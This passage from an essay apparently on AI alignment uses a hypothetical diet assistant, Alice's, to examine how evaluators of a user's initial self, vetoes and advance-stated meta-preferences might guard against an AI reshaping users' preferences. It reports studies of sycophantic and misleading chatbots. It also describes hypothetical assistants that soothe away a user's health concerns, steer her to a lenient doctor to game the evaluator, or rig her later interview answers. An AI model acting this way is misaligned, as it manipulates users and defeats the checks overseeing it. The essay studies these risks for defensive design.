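The diet examples assumed that the evaluator scores a plan much as Alice would have before she met the assistant, and that her veto reflects what she wants. Researchers have tested both in separate studies. Language models can predict a person's survey answers fairly well, but they do much worse on unfamiliar questions. People are mostly consistent over a week or two when nobody is trying to influence them, but they tend to give high ratings to chatbots that mislead or flatter them.

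### Simulating a named person

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered the widely used General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

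The first version of the study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate in matching people's survey answers as people were in reproducing their own answers two weeks later, which is different from matching 85% of the answers. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached about 70% on the same scale.

The revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the raw figures. The last column below shows each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

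| How the 150 survey answers were produced | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

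A score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. It is more informative to measure how far a simulation closes the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. The best simulation in the table closes 13.5 of the gap's 20.2 points, or about two thirds, which is a real achievement but still misses a third of the individual detail.

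A score of 100% wouldn't mean the model is perfect either. Suppose Alice has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Her answers in two sessions agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A model that knew her settled views perfectly would match her first session 90% of the time, so it would score $90\% / 82\% \approx 110\%$. Dividing by people's consistency makes a model look better when the people are less consistent.

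Interviews and surveys also helped the simulations predict personality traits, but they didn't help with the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour. An evaluator that learns about Alice from an interview could have the same weakness, since she may say she would happily give up bread when she wouldn't.

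### Testing the models on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of digital twins, language models that each simulate a particular person using detailed information about them. These twins used people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. An earlier study of the same twins had reported an accuracy of 88%, relative to people's own consistency, but hadn't compared them with simulations that used only demographics. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions.

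Accuracy depended on how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that said 6 on a seven-point scale when the person said 5 got 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins scored 0.748, which was not statistically significantly different from the 0.746 for simulations from demographics alone. A model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734.

The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. The demographic simulations answer 3 for both, and the twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point on average, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Better ranking could help a researcher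 compare people, but Alice's evaluator has to get the level right because its score decides whether a plan passes the threshold.

The twins also resembled the generic model more than the people they modeled. They were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the real participants and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. This bias is a particular problem for a hybrid, because its evaluator is supposed to object to AI influence on behalf of the initial self, and a language model may object less than the person would have.

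Newer models and richer data seem to have reduced some of these problems. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model and found that simulations based on demographics still resembled the generic model more than the person. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. But Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard attitude survey, while Peng and colleagues used many new studies, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) again finds that many models stay close to the population average or to their own default answers, this time on personality questionnaires. A low average error can hide this, because most people are fairly close to average.

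The model's accuracy also depends on who the person is. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, when the simulation had both the interview and the survey answers, its accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. A designer would still have to check accuracy for each group, because people whom the evaluator models poorly have to rely more on the veto.

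### From survey answers to unfamiliar plans

An evaluator has to predict what Alice, as she was in January, would think of a diet that nobody had designed yet and that she has never tried. This is harder than filling in a survey as she would, so a good survey score is only weak evidence that the evaluator can do it.

Interviews sometimes contain the answers to survey questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Such inferences are reasonable, but Alice's transcript may contain nothing that helps the evaluator predict how she will feel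 after two weeks without bread.

The model's training data may also include the question it is asked. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the training data included the classic result. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on five published experiments, and even the best simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The neutral reference for ranking diets depends on predictions of this kind.

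An assistant that picks the highest-scoring plan also tends to pick one that the evaluator overrates. Survey studies don't have this problem, because researchers don't choose questions according to how the model errs. Suppose there are 100 plans, all worth 0 to Alice, and the evaluator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring plan will score about 2.5 on average and still be worth 0. The evaluator can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong about the plan the assistant carries out. This is one of the better arguments for the veto, because Alice can discover that the chosen plan was overrated.

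The evaluator may also have to stand in for Alice's initial self for years, but the retests in these studies came after two weeks, and *Identity from the Outside* points out that the evidence from Park and colleagues isn't longitudinal. Someone could check whether a model of January's Alice predicts her answers in June, but if it failed, it would be hard to tell whether the model was wrong or Alice had changed.

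### How steady people are without an AI

People's judgments vary even when no AI is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and any violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

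On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the features favored different options. People who weighed more features were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide, though that link was weaker. So carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain the changes.

The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed slightly less when sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Having only 60 choices to estimate eight weights made some disagreement inevitable, but that imprecision alone wouldn't explain why the disagreement grew with time. The people who were least consistent in both their answers and their fitted models also changed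 how much importance they gave different features from session to session.

The least consistent people were harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent group. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of 5 points, but it did worse for every group. In three of four tests, the errors for the least consistent people also increased as they answered more questions after the training session. A fixed evaluator would presumably have the same difficulty and become less reliable for the people whose views change most.

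*Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes legitimate changes in people's choices, such as those from reflection or new values, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. But a list of choices doesn't record why people made them. Participants whose choices kept shifting may not yet have formed a view, or they may have thought carefully about each case and found it difficult. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

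The study is limited as evidence about vetoes because the patients were hypothetical, the participants were not medical professionals, and two weeks is a short time for someone's values to change. It still suggests that an assistant shouldn't infer too much from a single veto on a difficult question. Asking Alice again a few days later would help, but it would also give the assistant more time to persuade her.

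### Approval after contact with an AI

Liang and colleagues also tested their shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person consulted either the chatbot trained on immediate ratings or the one trained with simulated hindsight. Right after the conversation, participants gave the two chatbots almost the same score, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

The researchers then told buyers whether the product met their requirements. The average score for the first chatbot fell to 2.65, while the score for the second stayed almost the same, at 3.71. As a measure of regret, the researchers recorded whether buyers chose to return the product: 64% did with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Immediate ratings of the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase had served the buyer. So people rated the misleading advice well at the time, and many regretted following it only after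 the researchers told them the facts.

Advice about relationships is harder to check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

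Participants nevertheless rated the AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A separate experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts gave similar results, with larger effects on their judgments. Both experiments collected ratings immediately, so they can't show whether anyone later regretted the advice. In the live conversations, nobody independently checked who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to become more confident, though probably not all of them.

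*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Talking to a sycophantic AI about personal dilemmas consistently made people feel good in the moment, but it did not increase their intellectual humility or their sense of connection to the people in their lives, as support from other people typically does. If asked to rate these conversations, participants in the three-week study would probably have rated them well throughout.

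Flattery can also affect people's beliefs without giving them any new information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly can be drawn into false ones. In its simulations, this happened much less often to users who suspected that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but it still happened to some of them. Warning Alice about her assistant would therefore help, but she could still reason carefully from what it tells her and reach a false conclusion.

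*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use. Its authors include researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems.

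The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written for them. These users frequently expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me".

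Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a much lower share.

This doesn't show that people reliably notice when an AI has led them to act against their values. The researchers often identified those cases because the user expressed regret, and someone who has just told Claude that it made them do something stupid is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who regretted a message a month later, or never realised they had reason to, wouldn't appear in the count. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and the study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

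Sharma and colleagues also tested a model-based judge, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not substantially change the share of replies that were disempowering. The judge models people's preferences in general rather than one person's initial self, so it isn't quite the evaluator in the hybrid. But the result shows that a judge the AI can't influence during a conversation can still fail to select against disempowering replies.

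### When the two judges disagree

Suppose the evaluator approves a strict diet and Alice vetoes it in the second week. The same pair of verdicts could have at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What should probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Alice would have refused the diet in January too | Stop the diet and correct the evaluator |
| Learning | She tried the diet and found that it makes her miserable | Stop the diet and take her experience into account |
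| Passing mood | She slept badly and would accept the diet tomorrow | Pause the diet and ask again |
| Manipulation | The assistant has soothed away her concern for her health | Stop the diet, but don't let her new view guide later plans |

An advantage of the veto is that the assistant can stop before anyone knows which explanation is right. The explanation matters more when deciding whether to correct the evaluator, because correcting it to match a passing mood would make it worse, and correcting it to match the result of manipulation would give the AI the influence that the evaluator was supposed to prevent.

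Even without any influence or learning, the two judges would disagree quite often. Suppose the evaluator matches Alice's settled view on 80% of plans, and Alice departs from her own settled view 10% of the time, which is within the range from the kidney study. If these errors are independent, the judges disagree on

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 26\%$$

of plans. Now suppose that living with the assistant has reversed her settled view on 5% of plans. The judges disagree on 74% of those, which raises the overall rate to only 28.4%. About 13% of the disagreements then involve a plan on which her settled view has changed. The 80% and the 5% are made up, but the result shows how easily ordinary errors can hide a real change.

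It is harder still to tell whether a real change came from learning or manipulation. Let $D$ be the disagreement, $L$ learning and $N$ manipulation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(L \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid L)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(N)}.$$

If learning and manipulation are about equally likely to make Alice veto the diet, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and her veto barely changes the odds of learning versus manipulation. Whether someone concludes that she learned from experience or was manipulated will then depend on how much they already trusted the assistant.

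More evidence can rule out some of the explanations. If Alice still objects a week later, a passing mood becomes less likely. Developers can estimate how often the evaluator is wrong by testing it on answers it hasn't seen, which Alice gave before she met the assistant, but this won't tell them whether it is wrong about this diet. If her objection depends on a false belief, someone can show her the facts, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers.

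None of these checks separates learning from manipulation very well when the change concerns what Alice values. In both cases, she may hold her new view sincerely and still hold it a week later. In the rule-discovery experiment, the researchers knew the rule, so they could tell that people had become more confident without learning anything. Nobody has a correct answer to check against when the question is whether a burger is worth the risk to Alice's health. Her confidence doesn't show that she learned something, since flattery can raise it. Neither does a lack of regret, since most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs didn't regret them.

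Manipulation can also prevent a disagreement from appearing. If the assistant soothes Alice until she accepts a diet that she would otherwise have vetoed, the model of her and Alice herself both approve, and nobody investigates. Both may well err toward approval, because digital twins' answers showed less concern than real people's about some uses of technology, and real people gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them. A designer who looks only at vetoes will miss these cases.

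## Asking people in advance which changes in their preferences they accept

If Alice starts asking for burgers in June, neither her sincerity nor her persistence shows whether she has learned something or the assistant has manipulated her. But in January, designers can ask her which later changes of mind the assistant should follow and which it should disregard.

Alice's answers would also fix a flaw in the hybrid, which denies her the burger even if she has changed her mind for good reasons. If her initial self has said that a certain kind of change should count, the evaluator can take that change into account without giving her later self full control.

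### Wanting to want something

People's answers about which changes in their preferences they accept are meta-preferences. Some researchers use the word differently, for constraints that a system's designers choose. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of preferences about one's own preferences in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He describes an addict who craves a drug and also wants to be free of the craving, and he calls the desire to be free of it a second-order desire.

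He adds the case of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. So wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Alice might welcome a change in herself without wanting the assistant to act on it. Or she might wish she were never exhausted on Fridays, but still be glad if the assistant orders something quick when she is.

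The economist David George applied second-order preferences to markets in *Preference Pollution* (2001). A company can profit by making people crave something they would rather not crave. The customers have to live with the craving, much as a factory's neighbours have to breathe its smoke. Sales figures don't reveal the harm, because people are buying what they now want.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to the software that chooses which videos, products or posts people see. They call enjoying a film a guilty pleasure if the person wishes they didn't enjoy it, and a righteous pleasure if the person is happy to enjoy it. They divide dislikes in the same way, since a person can dislike exercise and be unhappy about disliking it.

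These categories help explain what happened to Alice in Carroll and colleagues' story. She presumably liked fast food all along, and the assistant's soothing removed her guilt about it. A system that compared her present preferences only with her present meta-preferences would find no conflict. To detect the change, it would need a record of what she thought before.

People also have preferences about what they will want in the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they feel they are missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender can therefore fail this person by changing their tastes in a way they didn't want, or by preserving tastes they would like to lose.

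Ashton and Franklin argue that earlier remedies for manipulation overlook this. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed that a recommender has no incentive to shape people's preferences if it chooses recommendations to suit the preferences they would have had without using it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising shifts that differ from those that random recommendations would cause. Neither method checks whether the user welcomes the shift. The first method would probably never recommend a mushroom recipe to the person who hopes to start liking mushrooms.

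The paper's title states its main claim, that any solution to manipulation *requires* knowledge of meta-preferences. The paper supports this with arguments, not experiments, and the claim is a little too strong. Designers can remove the incentive to manipulate without knowing anyone's meta-preferences, as the first remedy shows. But then they can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so they have to discourage both. That may be acceptable for a video feed, but not for an AI that people use to quit smoking or learn to enjoy exercise.

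### Change, permissible change and manipulation

Alice might be delighted to love salad by June but still object if the assistant used hypnosis to change her taste. Franklin and colleagues therefore add preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how a preference forms. These help distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Under the account of autonomy the researchers use, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

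Franklin and colleagues also collect some tests from behavioural science. Influence is manipulative under one test if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and objectionable under another if it serves the influencer's interests rather than the person's. These tests can conflict. For example, a fitness app that makes people feel guilty for missing a day may serve their goals without engaging their reflection. Franklin and colleagues don't say which test should take priority, and it seems reasonable to ask the person using the app.

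Ashton and Franklin side with those who think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works, rather than with philosophers who hold that it has to be hidden. On this view, the assistant's soothing messages are acceptable only if Alice agrees to them, and telling her what they are for is not enough.

An interviewer would need to ask about more than messages. In the framework Franklin and colleagues propose, preferences also change with people's surroundings, what they find easy and what they have been doing, since behaviour often comes before the preference. Alice may come to like salad if the assistant orders it for a month, or to want burgers if it keeps a burger button at the top of the screen, even though it has never argued for them.

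Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone can't reveal both what someone prefers and how rational they are, so the assistant can't work out her meta-preferences just by watching her. Someone who buys a burger every week might be happy with each one or regret each one. To tell which, an observer has to assume something about which choices are mistakes, or ask.

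### Scoring the change itself

The question here is closer to "if you came to want X by this route, should the AI act on it?" than to the usual survey question, "do you want X?" The standard Dynamic Reward MDP can't directly represent the answer, because its reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores an action and its effect on the world but doesn't include the person's next cognitive state, $\theta_{t+1}$. It can penalise the assistant for sending a soothing message, but the penalty is the same whether the message changes Alice's mind or she ignores it.

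Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their model expresses preferences about influence only implicitly, when some version of the person has a reward function that makes the influence optimal. They suggest letting reward functions score transitions between reward functions as well. (Folding $\theta$ into the state would also work, because $s_{t+1}$ would then include the new cognitive state.)

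One simple version gives each possible change a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = w_{\theta_0}(\theta \to \theta', c).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the initial self who answers the question, $\theta \to \theta'$ is the change, and $c$ is the route by which it happens. The evaluator then scores an outcome $x$ by

$$V(x) = (1-w)\,R_{\theta_0}(x) + w\,R_{\theta'}(x).$$

Only the initial self's preferences count when $w = 0$, and only the changed ones count when $w = 1$. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a similar weighted average in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) for decisions that will change what a person values. Here, the weight also depends on how the change comes about.

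These weights can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, though the two are formally identical. Bob would presumably give a weight of 0 to preferences he acquired through repeated exposure to conspiracy theories. Diana, if asked on a morning when she is well rested, might give 0.8 to the preferences she has after a nudge to exercise.

Carroll and colleagues anticipate a reply like this. They accept that the two cases look identical partly because the model leaves out relevant facts, but they doubt that designers could elicit all of those facts in practice. Their doubt is fair because nobody could ask about every change and every way it could come about. Asking in advance is useful only if a manageable number of answers covers most of what matters.

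### Alice answers three questions in January

Suppose an interviewer meets Alice before she starts using the assistant. In each of three cases, she is to imagine that it is June and she sincerely wants a burger:

1. Her doctor has looked at new test results and told her that an occasional burger would do no harm.
2. She has just worked a double shift and is exhausted.
3. The assistant has told her most evenings for months that she worries too much about food.

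For each cause of change, the interviewer asks Alice whether she would mind changing in this way, and how much weight the assistant should then give to her requests. She gives the doctor's advice 0.9 rather than 1 because she may have misunderstood it, and she gives the assistant's reassurance 0. She gives fatigue 0.3 because she doesn't want the assistant to ignore her when she is tired, but knows she makes poor choices when she orders after a double shift.

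Suppose scores run from −10 to 10 and the evaluator approves anything above zero. January Alice scores a burger at −6, and June Alice scores it at 4 in all three cases. January Alice objects less to a homemade pizza and scores it at −1, while June Alice again gives it a 4.

| Why Alice wants it | Weight | Burger | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's new advice | 0.9 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fatigue | 0.3 | −3 | 0.5 |
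| Assistant's reassurance | 0 | −6 | −1 |

Alice makes the same request and keeps her veto in every case, but she gets the burger only after the doctor's advice. She can have the pizza when she is tired, and she can have neither after months of reassurance.

The pizza example shows why the interviewer should ask for more than a yes or no. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. With a partial weight, tired Alice gets her way when little is at stake, but not when January Alice objects strongly.

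The limits on the scores also matter. If June Alice could report a craving of 100, the burger would score $0.7 \times (-6) + 0.3 \times 100 = 25.8$ when she is tired, despite the low weight given to her report. If she can report at most 10, the burger scores at most −1.2 and the evaluator still rejects it.

More than one of these things may have happened by June. Suppose Alice's request comes from the doctor's advice with probability $q$, and otherwise from the assistant's reassurance. The average weight is then $0.9q$, and the burger needs a weight above 0.6, so the evaluator should approve it only if $q$ is above two thirds. The assistant shouldn't estimate $q$ itself, because it may gain by attributing the request to the doctor.

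Still, this is easier than deciding in general whether Alice learned something or was manipulated. The relevant evidence now includes whether she saw a doctor, what the doctor told her and what the assistant sent her. Medical records and message logs can show much of that, although they can't prove whether the doctor's advice or the assistant's messages changed her mind.

The weights also give the assistant an incentive to influence which doctor Alice sees. The doctor's advice raises the burger's score from −6 to 3, so an assistant with nothing better to offer could gain by booking her an appointment with the most lenient doctor available. The interviewer should therefore ask separately about advice from a doctor the assistant chose.

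### How to ask

Direct questions like these are quick, but Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that wording can influence their answers. "Should the assistant overrule you when you're tired?" and "Should the assistant keep to the plan you made when you were rested?" could describe the same policy, yet the second sounds much more attractive. People may also struggle to say whether they mean 0.5 or 0.7, and that difference would decide whether Alice gets her burger. A choice between "no", "ask me again tomorrow" and "yes" might give steadier answers.

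Another option is to show people what the system has inferred about them. In an example from Ashton and Franklin, a recommender infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, and shows them this inference to confirm or reject. If they reject it, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly rather than a new taste. The user doesn't have to imagine much, but by then the system has already been influencing them.

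Interviewers can also describe complete cases and change one feature at a time, such as who gave the advice or how long the wish has lasted. This could reveal distinctions Alice wouldn't have thought to list. For example, she might accept reassurance from her sister but reject the same words from the assistant. But Franklin and colleagues observe that people often resolve unfamiliar dilemmas inconsistently, and the kidney study found that people can change their answers to the same question.

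The number of cases also grows quickly, since five routes, four kinds of food and three lengths of time already make 60. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that one could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing among them requires some prior idea of what people value and how their values fit together.

Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called moral graph elicitation that asks about this more directly. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Someone who begins by citing the Bible against abortion may, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. The method counts such a criterion as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something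 else, which helps filter out political slogans.

The participants then judge, for pairs of values, whether a person who moved from one to the other would become wiser in that particular situation. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

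That much agreement is impressive on such a divisive subject. But people can find a result fair even if it isn't wise, and Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so this isn't an independent assessment. The trial also asked many people to decide how a chatbot should behave, whereas Alice would be judging possible changes in herself.

An interviewer could adapt the comparison for her. One value might be keeping the promises she makes to herself about her health, and another might be enjoying meals with friends without counting calories. The interviewer could ask whether she would be getting wiser if she moved from the first to the second while her test results were good, and then whether she would be if they were bad. The assistant could use her answers in situations that nobody described to her, since one value can motivate many different requests.

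People's advance answers wouldn't be enough on their own. After months of reassurance, Alice could sincerely say that she now values relaxed meals with friends, a value she endorsed in January. Comparing her current values with her January answers shows where she ended up but not how she got there, so the comparison would have to be used alongside the weights on the routes by which preferences change.

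Edelman and colleagues object more generally to relying on meta-preferences. To discount some preferences, someone has to decide what counts as full information or as addiction, and a ranking of preferences doesn't include those standards. They propose "thick models of value", which are more structured representations of values that can record why a person holds them and how they are connected. A new value can count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. People can also use a new value to handle a conflict between values. For example, respect for the listener can help someone decide when honesty should give way to tact.

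Alice can supply some of these standards herself by saying which conditions should discredit her later wishes. But the objection is right that weights alone are hard to extend to new cases, so the interviewer should also ask for her reasons. If she trusts her doctor because the advice rests on test results, the evaluator could reasonably extend that trust to a dietitian who has read the same results, but probably not to a doctor who merely says that life is short. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and list distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

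### Changes that people cannot foresee

Ashton and Franklin suggest that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might. January Alice's answers are therefore likely to hold up against everyday temptation, but less so after an upheaval that changes her outlook.

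The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such upheavals transformative experiences in a 2014 book of that name. They teach a person something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Having a first child is a standard example. Carroll and colleagues describe Paul as arguing that decisions that change the self in this way have no rational basis. If so, January Alice can't properly assess what she would want after years of serious illness, so her answer is partly a guess.

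But she may be able to decide whom to trust about the illness without knowing what living with it would be like. She can give a weight of 1 to whatever she learns from the illness, and so defer to her later self without predicting what that self will want. This is fairly safe because the assistant didn't cause the illness and can't easily choose what she learns from it.

The same answer would be much riskier if the transformative experience were a year of close companionship with the assistant. Alice would give up the protection the evaluator was supposed to provide if she deferred completely to whoever she becomes, but refusing completely would rule out changes she might later consider the best thing that ever happened to her. This seems the hardest limit to overcome, because she can't know what either choice would mean without having had the experience, and better questions wouldn't give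 it to her.

### Whether the later self may change the answers

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also target meta-preferences, though they don't know how easy this would be. The recommender could first make users more willing to accept a change in their preferences, and then make that change with their apparent approval. An assistant that soothes Alice's guilt about burgers has already made her more willing to accept such a change.

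Using higher-order preferences to judge changes in lower-order ones leads to a regress, because the assistant might influence preferences at any level. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people's desire for consistency in their ethics is a third-order preference, and one could add any number of levels above it.

As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, George's reply is that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that when second-order preferences change too, we can still judge whether the person is better off as long as the two don't change in step. This reply is plausible for an advertisement that makes someone crave a snack they still wish they didn't want. It is less reassuring for an assistant that talks to Alice every evening, because the assistant could gradually change both what she wants and how she feels about wanting it.

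Designers therefore have to decide whether June Alice may revise the weights from January. If she never can, she is again locked in, this time to her January view of which preference changes to accept. But if she can revise them whenever she likes, then once she has been reassured she can raise the weight for reassurance from 0 to 1 and get her burger, so the January interview will have had no effect.

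A middle course is to use the current weights to decide which changes to those weights are allowed. June Alice could then change a weight only if she changed her mind about it in a way that the current weights allow. Her doctor could lead her to trust dietitians more, but the assistant's reassurance couldn't lead her to trust reassurance. The regress stops because each revision needs only the rules in force at the time. However, a series of allowed changes can still produce weights that January Alice would have rejected. For example, her doctor might recommend a support group that recommends an app, and the app might then persuade her to ignore her doctor.

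Carroll and colleagues also describe two standards for judging a nudge, a small intervention meant to steer someone's choice. Paul and Sunstein (2019) ask whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Reassured Alice would say yes, so her assistant would pass. Pettigrew (2022) requires that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, and the reassurance would fail that test. But this standard would also reject a change that January Alice opposed only because she lacked the experience to appreciate it.

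Choosing when the interviews happen and who conducts them can reduce some of these problems. If Alice answers before she first uses the assistant, it can't have influenced her, but she will have the least experience to draw on. Asking again every six months would let her use what she has learned. But the assistant could then influence her answers before each review, which would make the process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Carroll and colleagues raise a related worry that reassessing Pettigrew's weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

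Comparing interviews might at least give a warning. If the weight for reassurance rises from 0 to 0.7 over six months, someone should look at what the assistant has been telling her. The rise wouldn't prove manipulation, because people also come to trust advice that has served them well.

The assistant shouldn't conduct any of these interviews. Edelman and colleagues note that in long conversations it becomes hard to separate the preferences users would have reported themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. With a different interviewer, the assistant would at least not choose the questions. Another chatbot might be a poor choice, given the sycophancy Cheng and colleagues measured. A doctor or friend might do better, but would probably have their own views about burgers. No interviewer can undo the influence of the months of messages Alice has already read.

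It may therefore be best to treat the routes differently. Before Alice starts using the assistant, an independent interviewer could ask her how much weight to give changes it causes, and those weights would then stay fixed or only go down. Alice could revise the weights for changes caused by doctors, friends and illness as she gains experience with them. The drawback is that the assistant's advice could never gain more weight, even if it turned out to be better than her doctor's.

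## Approving the ways an AI may influence someone in advance

In January, Alice said how much weight a later change of mind should carry if it came from her doctor, from tiredness or from the assistant's reassurance. An AI that talks to her every day could change her in many other ways, and some of them will never occur to her or her interviewer. She needs a default answer for any influence she hasn't considered.

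Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, has suggested in online discussions that people choose in advance what they want to be influenced by. The AI would then filter out anything else that strongly changes their values. In effect, each person would keep a list of approved influence channels, the routes by which an AI can change what someone believes or wants. Christiano doesn't expect people to inspect everything an AI does for manipulation.

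A list of approved channels rules out new tricks from the start, whereas a list of forbidden channels lets a new trick work until someone notices it. An approved list therefore protects Alice from hypnosis even if she has never heard of it, but it also rules out good influences that she never thought of.

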